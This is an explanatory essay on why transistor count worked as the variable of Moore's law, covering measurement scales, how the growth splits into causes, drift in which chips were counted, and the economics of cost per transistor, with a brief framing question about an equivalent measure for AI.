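# Why transistor count worked as the variable of Moore's law, and whether AI has an equivalent

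## What did Gordon Moore count, and what makes a good variable for a technology law?

Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles about every two years. It is named after Gordon Moore, an American chemist who directed research at Fairchild Semiconductor, an early Californian chip maker, and later co-founded Intel. In 1965 he reported a doubling every year, and in *Progress in Digital Integrated Electronics* (Moore, 1975) he slowed the expected pace to a doubling every two years. For decades afterwards, the transistor count was shorthand for the progress of computing as a whole. Artificial intelligence (AI) has also improved quickly, but people who follow it track many numbers (test scores, sizes of systems, amounts of arithmetic), and none of these has become the same kind of shorthand. Whether one of them could depends on why the transistor count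 worked, and therefore on what Moore counted.

### Chips, wafers and yield

An integrated circuit, or chip, is a complete electronic circuit built in a single piece of semiconductor, usually silicon. Before chips, engineers bought the parts of a circuit separately and wired them together. These parts are called components. Moore (1995), in *Lithography and the Future of Moore's Law*, listed the four kinds he meant: transistors, which switch or amplify a current; resistors, which limit it; diodes, which pass it in only one direction; and capacitors, which store charge.

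Factories make many copies of a circuit at once on a wafer, a thin disc of silicon, then cut the wafer into dice that each carry one circuit. Some dice fail because of defects in the material or processing. The yield is the share of dice that work.

The main reason to doubt that chips had a future was yield, the share of manufactured devices that work. Moore recalled in *Moore's Law at 40* (2006) that factories of the time made single transistors at yields of 10 to 20 per cent, and critics reasoned that a circuit of eight transistors would work only if all eight did. At a yield of 20 per cent, that means about one working circuit in 390,000 (0.2 to the eighth power). But this calculation holds only if transistors fail independently, and by 1965 ordinary integrated circuits had yields comparable with those of individual devices.

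### What the 1965 article claimed

The trade magazine *Electronics* asked Moore to forecast the next ten years of the components industry. At the time, the armed forces bought most integrated circuits, and a chip cost considerably more than the same circuit built from separate parts. Moore wanted to convince readers that chips would become the cheaper option. According to Laws (2015), in *Moore's Law@50*, the article began as an internal Fairchild document meant to encourage customers to design the newest chips into their computers.

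Moore counted the number of components per circuit at which each component cost the least in a given year, not the number on the largest chip anyone could build. He argued that with fewer components, the maker got too little out of each piece of silicon and its package, and with more, falling yields pushed the cost per component back up. Moore (1965), in *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, put this minimum-cost complexity at 50 and said that it had grown by roughly a factor of two per year. He expected it to reach about 1,000 by 1970, with each component costing a tenth as much to make as in 1965, and 65,000 by 1975. He was confident about the short term and called the longer-term rate "a bit more uncertain", though he saw no reason for it to change much within ten years. The doubling every 18 months that many people still attribute to Moore does not appear in the article,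 and the Semiconductor History Museum of Japan (2019) reports that he insisted he never said it.

A law of this form fits in one line:

N(t) = N₀ × 2^(t/T)

N₀ is the number at the start, t the years since then, and T the doubling time, which for Moore was one year. Ten years of doubling multiply the starting number by 2^10, or 1,024, so a start of 50 leads to 51,200, not 65,000. Moore's later account helps explain the difference, because the last point on his graph was a laboratory device with about sixty components, slightly more than the 50 in the text. The first point was a single transistor from 1959. Doubling every year from that point, with N₀ = 1, gives 2^16, or 65,536, after the sixteen years to 1975.

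For half a century nobody outside Fairchild knew which devices the points on Moore's graph stood for. Harry Sello, who had worked under Moore there, kept a memo sheet with seven rectangles and some part numbers in Moore's handwriting, and his widow gave it to the Computer History Museum. Laws (2019), in *Madeleine Moment Connects Moore's Law Artifacts*, matched the sheet to a photograph of chips that Sello had prepared for a 1967 talk by Moore. The table compares the component counts from EEJournal's *Moore's Law and the Seven Devices* with a line that starts at one component in 1959 and doubles every year.

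| Year | Device | Components | Doubling line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1959 | single transistor | 1 | 1 |
| 1962 | logic gate | 7 | 8 |
| 1963 | half shift register | 18 | 16 |
| 1964 | flip-flop (stores one bit) | 34 | 32 |
| 1965 | decade counter | 58 | 64 |
| 1966 | shift register (after the article) | 125 | 128 |
| 1967 | gate array (after the article) | about 264 | 256 |

The 1963 entry is an inference. Sello's photograph for that year shows a different chip, with 33 components, but Laws proposes the half shift register because its 18 components match the height of the plotted point. The last two rows are weak evidence for the forecast, even though they appear to fit it, because Sello chose those chips to illustrate the trend.

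Five data points from one company are a thin basis for a ten-year forecast, and Moore said in his 1995 speech that he had not expected much precision. The article's figures are only roughly consistent. Growing from 50 components to 1,000 in five years requires doubling every 14 months, while growing from 1,000 to 65,000 in the next five requires doubling every 10 months.

"Law" is therefore a generous word. Carver Mead, an engineer at the California Institute of Technology, popularised the name in the 1970s. Gravity works whether or not anyone makes an effort. Moore's formula describes what engineers had managed so far, and nothing in it explains why they should manage it again next year. Laws calls it an observation, and in this context a technology law means just that: a regularity that people have observed and then extended. The name has since drifted. By 2006, Moore noted, people applied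 it to nearly any exponential change in technology, that is, to whatever makes a straight line on a graph with a logarithmic axis. (Taking logarithms to base two turns the formula into log₂ N = log₂ N₀ + t/T, a straight line on which every step upward is one more doubling.)

### Why a doubling needs a true zero

Many quantities rise over time, but it doesn't make sense to say that they double. In *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, the psychologist Stevens (1946) sorted scales by what people can conclude from their numbers. An ordinal scale gives only order. On the hardness scale for minerals, for example, a mineral of hardness 8 scratches one of hardness 4 but need not be twice as hard. An interval scale adds equal steps, so differences can be compared. A ratio scale adds a true zero, which "twice as much" needs in order to mean anything.

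Temperature shows the difference between the last two. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science*, an object at 60 °C is not twice as hot as one at 30 °C, because the zero of the Celsius scale is a convention. In Fahrenheit, the same temperatures are 140 and 86, a ratio of about 1.6. The Kelvin scale starts at absolute zero, the lowest possible temperature. On that scale the readings are about 333 and 303, so the hotter object is about 10 per cent hotter.

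A doubling time is meaningful only if the zero of the scale is not a convention. Suppose an index of some technology reads 10, 20 and 40 in three successive years, a doubling every year. If its zero is a convention, a second analyst may add 100 to every reading and get 110, 120 and 140. Both analysts find that the second year's gain was twice the first year's, but only the first finds a doubling every year, and neither is wrong. In general, if b is the amount added, a doubling from x to 2x becomes a ratio of (2x + b)/(x + b), which equals 2 only when b is zero. On a ratio scale, an analyst can change only the unit, which multiplies every reading by the same constant and leaves the doubling time unchanged. Stevens likewise reserved logarithmic transformations for ratio scales. An interval scale can still support a trend of so many points a year, while an ordinal scale can show only that one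 system ranks above another.

Counting is the ratio scale that everybody already uses, and Stevens named it first among ratio scales. Two people who count the components on a die do not need to agree on a unit. But the things counted have to be alike in the respect that matters. *S. S. Stevens Revisited* reproduces a later version of Stevens's table, which puts counts in the ratio row and raw test scores in the ordinal row, although a raw score is often itself a count of right answers. One question may be far harder than another, so somebody with 40 right answers does not necessarily have twice the ability of somebody with 20.

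Statisticians have never fully accepted this scheme. Velleman and Wilkinson, in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, objected that people who use it to choose statistical methods ignore old criticisms and newer developments in data analysis. Stevens himself had conceded that averaging ordinal data, though strictly improper, often gives useful results. This dispute is about which calculations are useful to an analyst, and it doesn't solve the problem of a doubling time that changes whenever someone moves the zero.

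Ratio-scale numbers can also be multiplied and divided by one another, which lets people catch mistakes in a way that rankings don't. Moore recalled that in 1964 three executives on a conference panel made separate forecasts. The first said the industry would produce 750 million logic gates a year, the second that a single wafer would hold 250,000 gates, and the third that a finished wafer would cost $10. Dividing the first number by the second gives only 3,000 wafers a year for the whole industry, and multiplying by the third gives a total manufacturing cost of $30,000 a year. The forecasts couldn't all be right, and the error was mostly in the first, which was far too low.

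### Inputs and outputs

An input measure is a quantity that goes into making a technology, such as the number of components in a computer. An output measure describes what the technology can do, such as the computer's speed and storage. In *Moore Evermore in Computer History Happy 50th Birthday to the Law*, the venture capitalist Jurvetson (2015) argued that nobody outside the chip companies cares about transistor counts, because customers buy computing speed and storage density. Following the inventor Ray Kurzweil, he prefers a version of the law that tracks the computing power $1,000 buys. This curve goes back more than a century, to machines that had no transistors. But extending it that far requires deciding how to compare a machine from the 1890 census with a modern processor, a decision that counting components on a chip doesn't require.

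The same division applies to AI. A model is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, called its parameters. Training sets these numbers, which no programmer writes by hand, by adjusting them repeatedly in response to data or feedback. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, with a rule for scoring the answers, that people use to compare models. The amount of arithmetic used to train a model is an input measure, and the model's score on a benchmark is an output measure.

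### Six properties to test

No standard theory sets out what the variable of a technology law needs. The following is a working checklist, drawn up for the comparison between chips and AI:

1. People can count it, and two careful observers get the same number.
2. It adds up, and its growth splits into separate causes.
3. Engineers can raise it on purpose.
4. It tracks cost: as it rises, the same function gets cheaper.
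5. It tracks performance: as it rises, the technology does more, or does it faster.
6. It can serve as a shared target without losing its meaning.

Most of these properties have some basis in Moore's papers. Cost is part of the definition of what he counted. On the third property, he wrote in 1965 that no law of nature stood in the way of higher yields: "Only the engineering effort is needed." On the fifth, he noted that shrinking a circuit lets it run faster for the same power per unit of area. Ten years later he divided the growth in the count among larger chips, finer lines and cleverer layouts. The sixth property is missing from the 1965 article, in which Moore made a forecast but did not ask anyone to meet it.

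A variable can have several of these properties and still be a poor guide. Wafer diameter is an example. It can be measured with a ruler, on a ratio scale, and engineers increased it on purpose, from three-quarters of an inch in 1959 to 300 millimetres by the time of Moore's 2006 account. In 1975 Moore said that wafers were growing about as fast as dies and would probably continue to. A colleague at Intel later pointed out that this implied a 57-inch wafer by 2000. Even a wafer that size would have produced more chips without making them faster.

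## Was the number of components really one countable thing for sixty years?

Of the six properties, the first two fit the number of components best. People can count components, and the growth in their number splits into separate causes. Components are discrete and their count has a true zero, so anybody can add the transistors on one chip to those on another.

Moore did that addition for the whole industry. He took the worldwide output of semiconductor devices each year and estimated how many transistors they contained. By the mid-2000s the total was more than 10^18 a year, which by his estimate exceeded the number of characters the world printed in a year, including newspapers, photocopies and computer printouts. For part of the 1970s, factories made more transistors each year than had existed when the year began. These totals are estimates of a definite quantity, and they follow a smoother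 curve than the industry's revenue, which rose and fell.

### Splitting sixteen doublings into causes

The number of components on a chip is the chip's area multiplied by the number of components in each unit of area. The second number depends on how fine a pattern the factory can print and on how little silicon the designer wastes. So the count is a product of three things:

N = A × (1/s²) × c

A is the area of the chip, s is the average of the printed line width and the gap between lines, and c is the number of components that designers fit into each square of side s.

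In his 1975 speech, Moore worked out how much A and s had changed between the first planar transistor of 1959, built flat in the surface of the wafer, and a memory chip Intel was introducing. Chip area had grown about 20-fold. Lines had narrowed from about 25 micrometres on the first chips of 1961 to 5 micrometres, and the trend in line widths and gaps gave a 32-fold rise in density over the whole period. Together these explain a factor of 640. His 1965 forecast called for about 65,000, which left a factor of about 100 that he attributed to "circuit and device cleverness". Designers had given more of the surface to components and less to the strips that isolate them and the wires that join them.

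Factors multiply, but doublings add, so the split is easier to read in doublings (the base-two logarithm of each factor).

| Cause, 1959–1975 | Growth | Doublings | Years per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger chips | ×20 | 4.3 | 3.7 |
| Finer lines | ×32 | 5.0 | 3.2 |
| Cleverness | ×100 | 6.6 | 2.4 |
| All three | ×64,000 | about 16 | 1.0 |

A straight line on a graph doesn't show when it will bend, but engineers can examine the limits of each of these causes separately. Larger chips required fewer defects per unit of area, and Moore expected manufacturers to keep reducing defects as long as doing so was profitable. He foresaw no basic problem with finer lines until they reached about one micrometre. Cleverness, however, was nearly used up. The 1975 chip was a charge-coupled device (CCD), a memory that stores bits as packets of charge and passes them from cell to cell. Its cells need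 no electrical contacts of their own and sit about as close together as the printing allows, so Moore thought better layouts could add at most another factor of four, or two more doublings.

Without the cleverness row, 9.3 doublings remain over 16 years, or one every 21 months. Moore forecast a doubling every two years, a figure that came partly from rounding. He explained in 2006 that cleverness had supplied nearly half of the progress and that he had rounded this to half for simplicity, which turns one doubling a year into one every two years.

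Cleverness is also the least certain of the three causes, because Moore did not measure it. He divided the total by the two factors he had measured and called the remainder cleverness, so any error in the total ends up there. Tuomi, in *The Lives and Death of Moore's Law*, noticed that the 1975 chip stored 16,384 bits, that Moore's graph places it at roughly 32,000 components, and that his arithmetic treats it as having 64,000. With 32,000, the cleverness factor is 50 instead of 100, or 5.6 doublings instead of 6.6. This is a fair criticism of the speech, but it doesn't affect the forecast, because the rate after cleverness runs out depends only on area and line width. That rate is one doubling every 21 months whichever total is right.

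The later record also supports the split. The journalist Samuel K. Moore reports in *The Node Is Nonsense* (2020) that the linear dimensions of transistors had shrunk roughly 1,000-fold since 1971, while the number of transistors on a chip had grown about 15-million-fold. That growth is about 24 doublings in 49 years, or one every 25 months. If density rises with the square of the shrinkage, smaller transistors account for a factor of a million, or 20 of the 24 doublings. Larger chips and cleverness account for the remaining factor of 15. Because the 1,000 is a round figure and is squared, that remainder could easily be twice or half as large, but smaller transistors clearly account for most of the growth.

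### From components to transistors

The unit changed once, from all components to transistors alone. In IEEE Spectrum's *The Multiple Lives of Moore's Law*, the lithography specialist Chris Mack writes that many early chips had more resistors than transistors. The half shift register that probably supplied Moore's point for 1963 had ten transistors and eight resistors, according to EEJournal. Later circuits used metal-oxide-semiconductor (MOS) transistors, which needed fewer other parts, and people began to count only transistors. Tuomi dates the change to the mid-1970s.

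On memory chips, the transistor and component counts continued to differ. Dynamic random-access memory (DRAM), the usual main memory of a computer, stores each bit in a cell made of one transistor and one capacitor. A 16-kilobit DRAM therefore has about 16,000 transistors but about 33,000 components. That factor of two, or one doubling, affects any judgment of whether the 1965 forecast came true. Mack, who uses the 32,000 figure for the 1975 CCD, says Moore was "only a factor of two off".

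### Which chips went on the graph

The choice of chips changed far more than the unit being counted. The argument against a single Moore's law is that the name has covered several successive laws, each with a different rule for which chips to count.

In 1965 Moore was writing about the number of components per chip that minimized the cost of each component. In 1975 he plotted the most complex chips available, and by 1979 he was calling the curve a limit. Tuomi observes that most of Intel's chips from the two years before the 1979 graph fall below its curve by a factor of ten, a hundred or even a thousand. The CCD that anchored the 1975 graph stayed on the market for only a few months, so it was probably not the cheapest way to buy a component. Intel's 8080 processor, which Tuomi also places in 1975, had 4,500 transistors, about a seventh of the CCD's component count.

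The 1975 graph also shows no chips for 1965 to 1968. Moore explained in 1979 that products close to the limit had been hard to find. According to Tuomi, Moore gave two causes for the shortage. Packages had room for too few connecting wires, and complex chips tended to be so specialised that no manufacturer could sell enough of one design to pay for it. Leaving these years off makes sense on a graph of what factories could produce, but on a graph of what they actually produced, it overstates their record. It is unclear how far below the line the missing chips would have fallen, because the inference rests on Moore's remark and not on counts. The chips that Sello picked for 1966 and 1967 sit almost exactly on the line, which makes the gap harder to understand.

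Readers soon forgot that Moore had plotted only the best chips. In 1977 Robert Noyce, who had founded Intel with Moore, reprinted the data in *Science* and *Scientific American*. Moore's caption had specified "complex integrated circuits", but Noyce's in *Science* mentioned only circuit complexity, so the graph could now be mistaken for one of chips in general. Noyce's articles also reached a much wider public than the speech had.

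Moore's 1975 forecast was wrong about when growth would slow. He expected CCD memories to keep the count doubling every year until about 1980, and to double every two years after that. He based this on inside knowledge of products that other people had not yet seen. But alpha particles from the packaging material wiped out bits stored in the CCD memories, which Moore later called "a disaster", and Intel introduced no more of them after the first. The count began doubling every two years immediately. Five yearly doublings would have multiplied it by 32, while doubling every two years multiplies it by about 5.7 over the same period, so his projection for 1980 was nearly six times too high.

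### Memory chips and processors

By the early 1980s many people understood Moore's law as a rule about memory chips. A DRAM repeats one simple cell, so its component count depends little on the designer and mostly on what the factory can make. The market had also settled on a few kinds of product and on MOS circuits, after a decade of competition among at least eleven families of logic circuit. Both changes made chips easier to compare across years. From then on the pace was also steadier, partly because Japanese competitors took the business of any manufacturer that fell behind.

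An exponential curve fitted to 43 DRAM chips introduced between the late 1970s and the mid-1990s doubles about every 26 months and accounts for 76 per cent of the variance in the data. The fit's growth rate of 31 per cent a year agrees with that doubling time only if it is a continuous rate, the r in e^(rt). Doubling then takes 0.693/0.31, or about 2.2 years, which is 27 months. At 31 per cent compounded annually, doubling would take 31 months.

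The 43 data points are also densities, in transistors per square millimetre, so they leave out the growth in chip area, which was one of Moore's three causes. That probably explains much of the difference from Mack's figure in IEEE Spectrum, a doubling time of about 18 months for the number of transistors on a memory chip.

Processors followed a different course. Tuomi charted Intel's microprocessors, including the many variants that most versions of the graph leave out, and found that transistor counts doubled about every 22 months in the first decade. After the 80386 family appeared, doubling took closer to 33 months, and across the Pentium, Pentium Pro and Pentium II families it took about 54. Counts then rose sharply because Intel had begun to put more cache, a fast memory that had partly been on separate chips, onto the same piece of silicon as the processor. A Celeron processor from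 June 1998 had 7.5 million transistors, while a version Intel released a couple of months later had 19 million, and all the extra transistors were memory.

In Microprocessor Report (2004), Tom Halfhill responded to the complaint that adding cache was a "cheesy" way to chase Moore's law. He argued that the law had never distinguished between memory transistors and logic transistors (the ones that calculate), and that cache can improve a processor's performance as much as extra logic can. He was right about the counting, but the episode shows that a chip's transistor count can jump without any advance in how transistors are made, if designers move parts from one chip to another.

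Plotting a chip on a graph of Moore's law also requires choosing a date for it. The 16-kilobit DRAM reached the market in 1976, but Tuomi argues that it perhaps belongs in 1983 if dated by the volume shipped, which is a better guide to when it was cheapest to make. If the count doubles every two years, that seven-year shift changes the expected count by a factor of 11. Most graphs don't indicate which date they use.

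| Version | What people counted | Which chips | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moore, 1965 | components | cheapest per component | 12 months |
| Moore, 1975 | components | most complex | 12 months, then 24 from about 1980 |
| DRAM fit, late 1970s to mid-1990s | transistors per square millimetre | memory | about 26 months |
| Tuomi's chart, 1971 to late 1990s | transistors | Intel processors | 22 months, then 33, then 54 |

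Tuomi concluded that Moore's law "never was valid". The table supports him if the law means a single rule with a constant rate. But his own figures for Intel run from 2,250 transistors in 1971 to 42 million in 2000, which is 14.2 doublings in 29 years, or one every 24.5 months. Some of the closeness to a two-year doubling time is luck, because the Pentium 4, with most of its transistors in cache, arrived in time to make up for slower growth in the 1990s. Still, the count doubled about every two years over those three decades, and extending the period to 2020 gives nearly the same rate.

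Halfhill's test shows how much the projection depends on the doubling rate. He started from 50 transistors in 1965, replacing Moore's components with transistors without comment, and projected to 2004. Doubling every 12 months gives 27.4 trillion transistors, every 18 months 3.3 billion and every 24 months 37 million. Real chips in 2004 ranged from 125 million transistors in a Pentium 4 to 592 million in the largest Itanium 2, a server processor that cost $4,226. Halfhill judged the 24-month projection "just about right" for an economical processor, although the Pentium 4 had more than three times the predicted number.

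Generous verdicts like that one have kept the law alive. A forecaster in 1965 had only the version with a 12-month doubling time, which gave a count for 2004 that was too high by a factor of tens of thousands. People who can pick the rate, the chip and the date after seeing the data will usually find a version that fits.

### Names, densities and the edge of the chip

Chip makers also label each generation of manufacturing technology, or node, with a length in nanometres. For a long time, according to Samuel Moore, this label matched both the length of the transistor's gate, the electrode that switches it on and off, and the half-pitch, which is half the distance from the start of one metal wire to the start of the next. Both lengths shrank by about 30 per cent with each generation, so a transistor took up about half the area (0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 0.5) and the density roughly doubled.

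The link broke in the mid-1990s, when manufacturers began to shrink gates faster than everything else. Transistors from the 130-nanometre node had 70-nanometre gates. Intel's 22-nanometre node of 2011 had 26-nanometre gates, a 40-nanometre half-pitch, and 8-nanometre-wide fins (the upright strips of silicon that carry the current). Paolo Gargini, an Intel veteran who chairs the industry's roadmap group, said that by then the number had nothing to do with any dimension on the chip. IEEE's *The International Roadmap for Devices and Systems* (2020), the group's shared schedule of technical targets, includes a figure titled "Industry unrealistic node nomenclature". In *Let's clear up the node naming mess*, a commentary published by TelecomTV, Intel complained that some manufacturers had moved to the next name with little or no gain in density, and asked for a standard way to measure density.

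Gargini proposed replacing the label with three numbers: the smallest distance from one gate to the next, the smallest distance from one wire to the next, and the number of layers of transistors. The 5-nanometre node would then be called G48M36T1. The first two numbers multiply to 1,728 square nanometres, roughly the least area a transistor can occupy, which would allow about 580 million transistors per square millimetre. The densest array reported for a 5-nanometre process, a block of cache memory, reached 286 million, about half of that. Cache memory packs more densely than anything else on a processor because its cells are regular.

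Blocks of logic are less dense, so a single density figure depends on what the chip contains. In 2017, Mark Bohr of Intel suggested a weighted average of two common logic circuits, one small and one large, with memory measured separately. The engineering firm Arm gave up on a single measure and took densities from the blocks of complete processor designs. A group of academics, mostly from Berkeley and Stanford, proposed reporting three densities, for logic, main memory and the connections between them, but left open how to measure logic density. Intel's chief technology officer, Michael Mayberry, thought no single number could capture how good a node is, though he preferred an imperfect agreed measure to the existing labels. They all agreed on what a transistor is, but disagreed about which transistors to average over and whether an average is what a customer needs.

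"Per chip" has also become harder to define. Intel's Stratix 10, a processor whose circuits customers can reconfigure, packages a main die with several smaller ones, called chiplets, two of which are memory. The transistor count could cover the main die or the whole package. Intel's *Moore's Law* credits advanced packaging, along with new materials, with keeping up the pace of the law, which is easier to maintain if the whole package counts. Stacked dice raise the same question. The academics' proposal counts everything in the volume above a square millimetre, so a second layer of transistors could nearly double the density without making any transistor smaller.

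Cerebras, which makes processors for machine learning, went the other way and built a single chip the size of a wafer. At the 100 million transistors per square millimetre that Samuel Moore gives for the 7-nanometre node, a chip of one square centimetre holds 10 billion. The largest square that fits on a 300-millimetre wafer is about 212 millimetres on a side and would hold about 4.5 trillion. That is 450 times as many identical transistors, or nearly nine doublings, which would take more than 17 years at the two-year rate. Gordon Moore's 1965 definition at least offers a way to compare the two chips, by the size at which each transistor costs least, but a rule that counts transistors on the largest chip has no such check.

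### How much the drift matters

The unit being counted hardly changed. Counting only transistors instead of all components changes the count on a memory chip by about one doubling, compared with some 24 doublings since 1971. The choice of chip or date can shift a count by a factor of about ten, or three to four doublings, which is enough to ruin a five-year forecast but not to hide a fifty-year trend. The population of chips and the rate of doubling did change several times, and people often chose both after seeing the data.

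It would be unfair to reject a measure of AI progress because its doubling time has changed or because analysts keep replacing the systems they plot, since Moore's law remained useful despite both faults. It is harder to find a measure whose unit keeps its meaning as the systems change, and whose growth is large enough that disputes over which systems to plot matter little.

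## Why did putting more components on a chip make each one cheaper?

Rising component counts mattered outside the chip factories mainly because they made each component cheaper. At first this happened because much of a chip's cost did not depend on how many components it had. In the mid-1960s most of that cost was the package, the case and connections that let engineers wire a chip into a machine. Moore wrote in 1965 that packaging cost so much more than the silicon inside it that makers had no incentive to improve yields. A package cost about the same whether it held ten components or twenty, so for simple circuits, doubling the number of components nearly halved the cost of each.

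Larger circuits had lower yields because they had more places for a fault to occur, and this raised the cost of each component. Moore drew the combined effect as a U-shaped curve for each year, with the lowest cost per component at about ten components per circuit in 1962 and about 50 in 1965.

### A model of the curve

A simple model, which is an illustration and not Moore's own calculation, reproduces this shape. Suppose that making and packaging a chip costs K, whatever it carries, and that faults fall at random, one for every m components on average. A chip with n components then has no faults with probability e^(−n/m), where e is about 2.718. On average the maker has to build e^(n/m) chips to get one that works, so each component on a working chip costs

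c(n) = K × e^(n/m) / n

Dividing by n spreads the fixed cost K over the components, and the exponential raises the cost per component to account for defective chips. The cost per component is lowest where the slope of its logarithm, ln K + n/m − ln n, is zero. This gives 1/m − 1/n = 0, so the cheapest size is n = m, where each component costs K × e/m. If m doubles, the cheapest size doubles and the lowest cost per component halves. The table sets K at one dollar and compares a factory where m is 50, the cheapest size Moore gave for 1965, with one where m is 1,000, his forecast for 1970.

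| Components per chip | Cost of each, m = 50 | Cost of each, m = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 12.2 cents | 10.1 cents |
| 50 | 5.4 cents | 2.1 cents |
| 100 | 7.4 cents | 1.1 cents |
| 250 | 59 cents | 0.5 cents |
| 1,000 | about $485,000 | 0.27 cents |

The curve is much steeper above the best size than below it. In the factory where m is 50, a chip with a fifth of the best number of components costs 2.2 times as much per component, while one with five times the best number costs 11 times as much. In 1995, Moore used this steepness to explain that he had treated the chip with the lowest cost per component and the most complex chip as nearly the same because nobody could afford to go far past the minimum. This partly excuses his switch from one to the other in 1975.

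The better factory also cuts the cost of the old 50-component circuit from 5.4 to 2.1 cents per component, because it scraps fewer chips. But most of the saving comes from moving to the new best size, which reduces the cost per component by a further factor of nearly eight.

The cost per component is lowest when a chip has m = 1/(D × a) components, where D is the number of fatal faults per square centimetre and a is the area of each component in square centimetres. Halving D by making the factory cleaner therefore reduces that lowest cost as much as halving a by making the components smaller.

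### Why Moore forecast a smaller saving

In the model, raising the best size from 50 to 1,000 components cuts the lowest cost per component 20-fold, but Moore forecast only a tenfold cut. *Moore's Law and the Economics of Semiconductor Price Trends* (Flamm, 2004) explained the forecast by assuming that the package made up most of the cost of a chip and that this cost stayed constant, so that ten times as many components would each cost a tenth as much. This matches Moore's forecast of cost but not his forecast of a 20-fold increase in size.

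Both of Moore's numbers can be right if the best chip of 1970 cost about twice as much to make as the best chip of 1965. This is plausible because Moore did not expect finer lines to be necessary, and without them most of the extra components would need extra silicon. Suppose a chip in 1965 cost a dollar, with 95 cents for the package and 5 cents for the silicon. With 20 times the silicon in the same package, and the same share of chips scrapped, it would cost $1.95. Moore gave no such breakdown, and he may have been rounding, but the example shows how silicon could grow from a small share of the cost to about half.

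A fault also does less damage than the model assumes. *Measuring Moore's Law* (Flamm, 2021) describes how processor makers build in spare circuits, and how they switch off a faulty section of memory and sell the chip as a cheaper version. A dozen versions may come from one design. These methods can make a large chip worth producing even if few copies are perfect.

### Silicon as real estate

By 1975 the package was no longer the main expense. According to Flamm, processing the wafers in ever more expensive factories accounted for most of the cost of a chip. Processing a wafer costs roughly the same however many transistors the pattern on it contains, so the fixed cost now belonged to each square centimetre of silicon instead of each chip. The cost of a transistor became

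cost per transistor = cost of a square centimetre of good silicon × area of one transistor

where "good" silicon is the silicon in chips that work.

A higher count therefore no longer always meant cheaper transistors. A chip with 20 times as many transistors at the same density uses 20 times as much silicon and costs at least 20 times as much, so its transistors are no cheaper. Only a higher density makes them cheaper, but a chip's transistor count depends on both its density and its size. The wafer-sized chip from Cerebras is the extreme case, with hundreds of times as many transistors as an ordinary chip, none of them cheaper because of its size.

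Moore made the same point in 2006 by saying that the industry sold real estate. He said the price of chip area had stayed on the order of a billion dollars an acre for as long as he had been in the business, with microprocessors at about $2 billion an acre and memory at about $0.8 billion. A billion dollars an acre is about $25 per square centimetre. If that price holds while the density doubles, the price per transistor halves.

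The price of silicon held steady even though the machines that process it became far more expensive. Moore recalled that a typical piece of equipment cost about $12,000 when Intel started in 1968, and he expected it to cost $12 million by the late 1990s. The newer equipment processed about as many wafers per hour as the old, and each wafer had only 16 times the area. Higher yields and busier machines had made up for much of the extra expense, but in 1995 he warned that little room remained to improve either. Larger wafers also helped, because a machine that handles a whole wafer at a time gets more chips from each pass.

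### What a forecaster could learn from the count

Flamm used these regularities to forecast prices. Until the mid-1990s, a new node arrived about every three years and halved the area of a transistor. If the cost of good silicon per square centimetre stays constant, the cost of a transistor also halves every three years, a fall of 21 per cent a year. For the later period, when nodes arrived every two years, the same calculation gives a fall of 29 per cent a year.

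Actual prices fell faster, by roughly 30 per cent a year between 1974 and 1995 for both memory chips and microprocessors, adjusted for quality. For memory, Flamm traced the difference to better design. Each new generation held four times as many bits. With finer lines alone, the chip would have doubled in size, but it grew only about 1.4-fold. That cut the silicon per bit to 0.35 of its previous value every three years, or by 30 per cent a year. The price figures did not use any data on chip size, so the agreement is a check on the method, at least for memory chips.

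Moore's own comparison of 1960 with 1995 gives an even faster rate. A memory chip with more than four million transistors cost less in 1995 than a single transistor had in 1960, and he estimated that the cost per transistor had fallen about ten million-fold. That is a factor of ten every five years, the same rate he had forecast for 1965 to 1970. The match is partly luck, because both end figures are round numbers, memory transistors are the cheapest kind, and a transistor in 1960 came in its own package.

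Transistor density was therefore useful for predicting prices. Buyers could expect the same circuit to cost less each year, which gave them reasons to put electronics into more products. Manufacturers had a reason to keep up, because a firm with an older process sold the same expensive silicon with fewer transistors on it. A forecaster who knew only when the next node would arrive could make a reasonable guess about prices, though not an exact one. In the late 1990s prices fell by more than 60 per cent a year, faster than Flamm could explain even with his most generous assumptions about technology. He attributed the extra decline to temporary causes, such as fiercer competition, and predicted in 2004 that it would not last.

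### When prices stopped falling so fast

He was right that it would not last, but his forecast of falls of 40 per cent or more a year turned out much too high. The figures in the table come from the price indexes in his 2021 study. Two of them are official series, and the third is Flamm's own estimate of what Intel's desktop processors would have cost if their features had not changed. (Economists call this a hedonic index: it estimates how much of a price each feature explains and then tracks the rest.)

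| Price index | Earlier period | Change per year | Later period | Change per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korean exports of main memory | 2005–2011 | −37.9% | 2011–2016 | +2.3% |
| US producer prices, microprocessors | 1995–1999 | −50.5% | 2011–2015 | −3.0% |
| Intel desktop processors, Flamm's estimate | 1998–2001 | −71.5% | 2010–2014 | −3.5% |

The economists Byrne, Oliner and Sichel came to the opposite conclusion about Intel. They estimated that its processor prices, adjusted for quality, kept falling about as fast as before. They measured quality by how quickly a processor ran a standard set of programs. Flamm objects that speed may reflect what buyers want but not what a chip costs to make, and that leaving out other features distorts the result. When he simulated a market in which the true price fall was $10, an estimate based on speed alone found a fall of $75.

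The three economists had also suggested that Intel's published prices stopped reflecting what customers paid after 2006. Flamm compared the published prices of 163 desktop processors with internet retail prices from 2000 to 2010 and found no change in the relationship. This is good evidence about retail prices, but it is weaker evidence about what large computer makers paid, because they buy most of the processors at unpublished prices.

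Even perfect price data would not show how manufacturing costs had changed, because a maker with little competition can keep its savings instead of lowering prices. By 2011 three companies sold between 80 and 90 per cent of the world's main memory. Flamm therefore also looked for evidence on manufacturing costs, which is scarcer and comes mostly from companies with a stake in the findings.

Intel published two contradictory histories of its cost per transistor. In 2012 its figures showed the cost falling by about 30 per cent a year in the mid-2000s and by about 18 per cent a year at its two newest nodes. In 2015 its figures showed falls of only 12 to 18 per cent a year for the same decade, followed by a faster fall of 19 per cent a year to the 14-nanometre node. A transistor at the 22-nanometre node cost about a ninth as much as one at 90 nanometres on the 2012 figures, but about a quarter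 as much on the 2015 figures. Flamm suspects that Intel had switched from counting transistors on real chips to using a theoretical density, which leaves out the extra space that wiring takes up. Intel also forecast a fall of 21 per cent a year to its 10-nanometre node, but the node arrived about two years late, which reduces the fall to 9.7 per cent a year on Intel's cost estimate.

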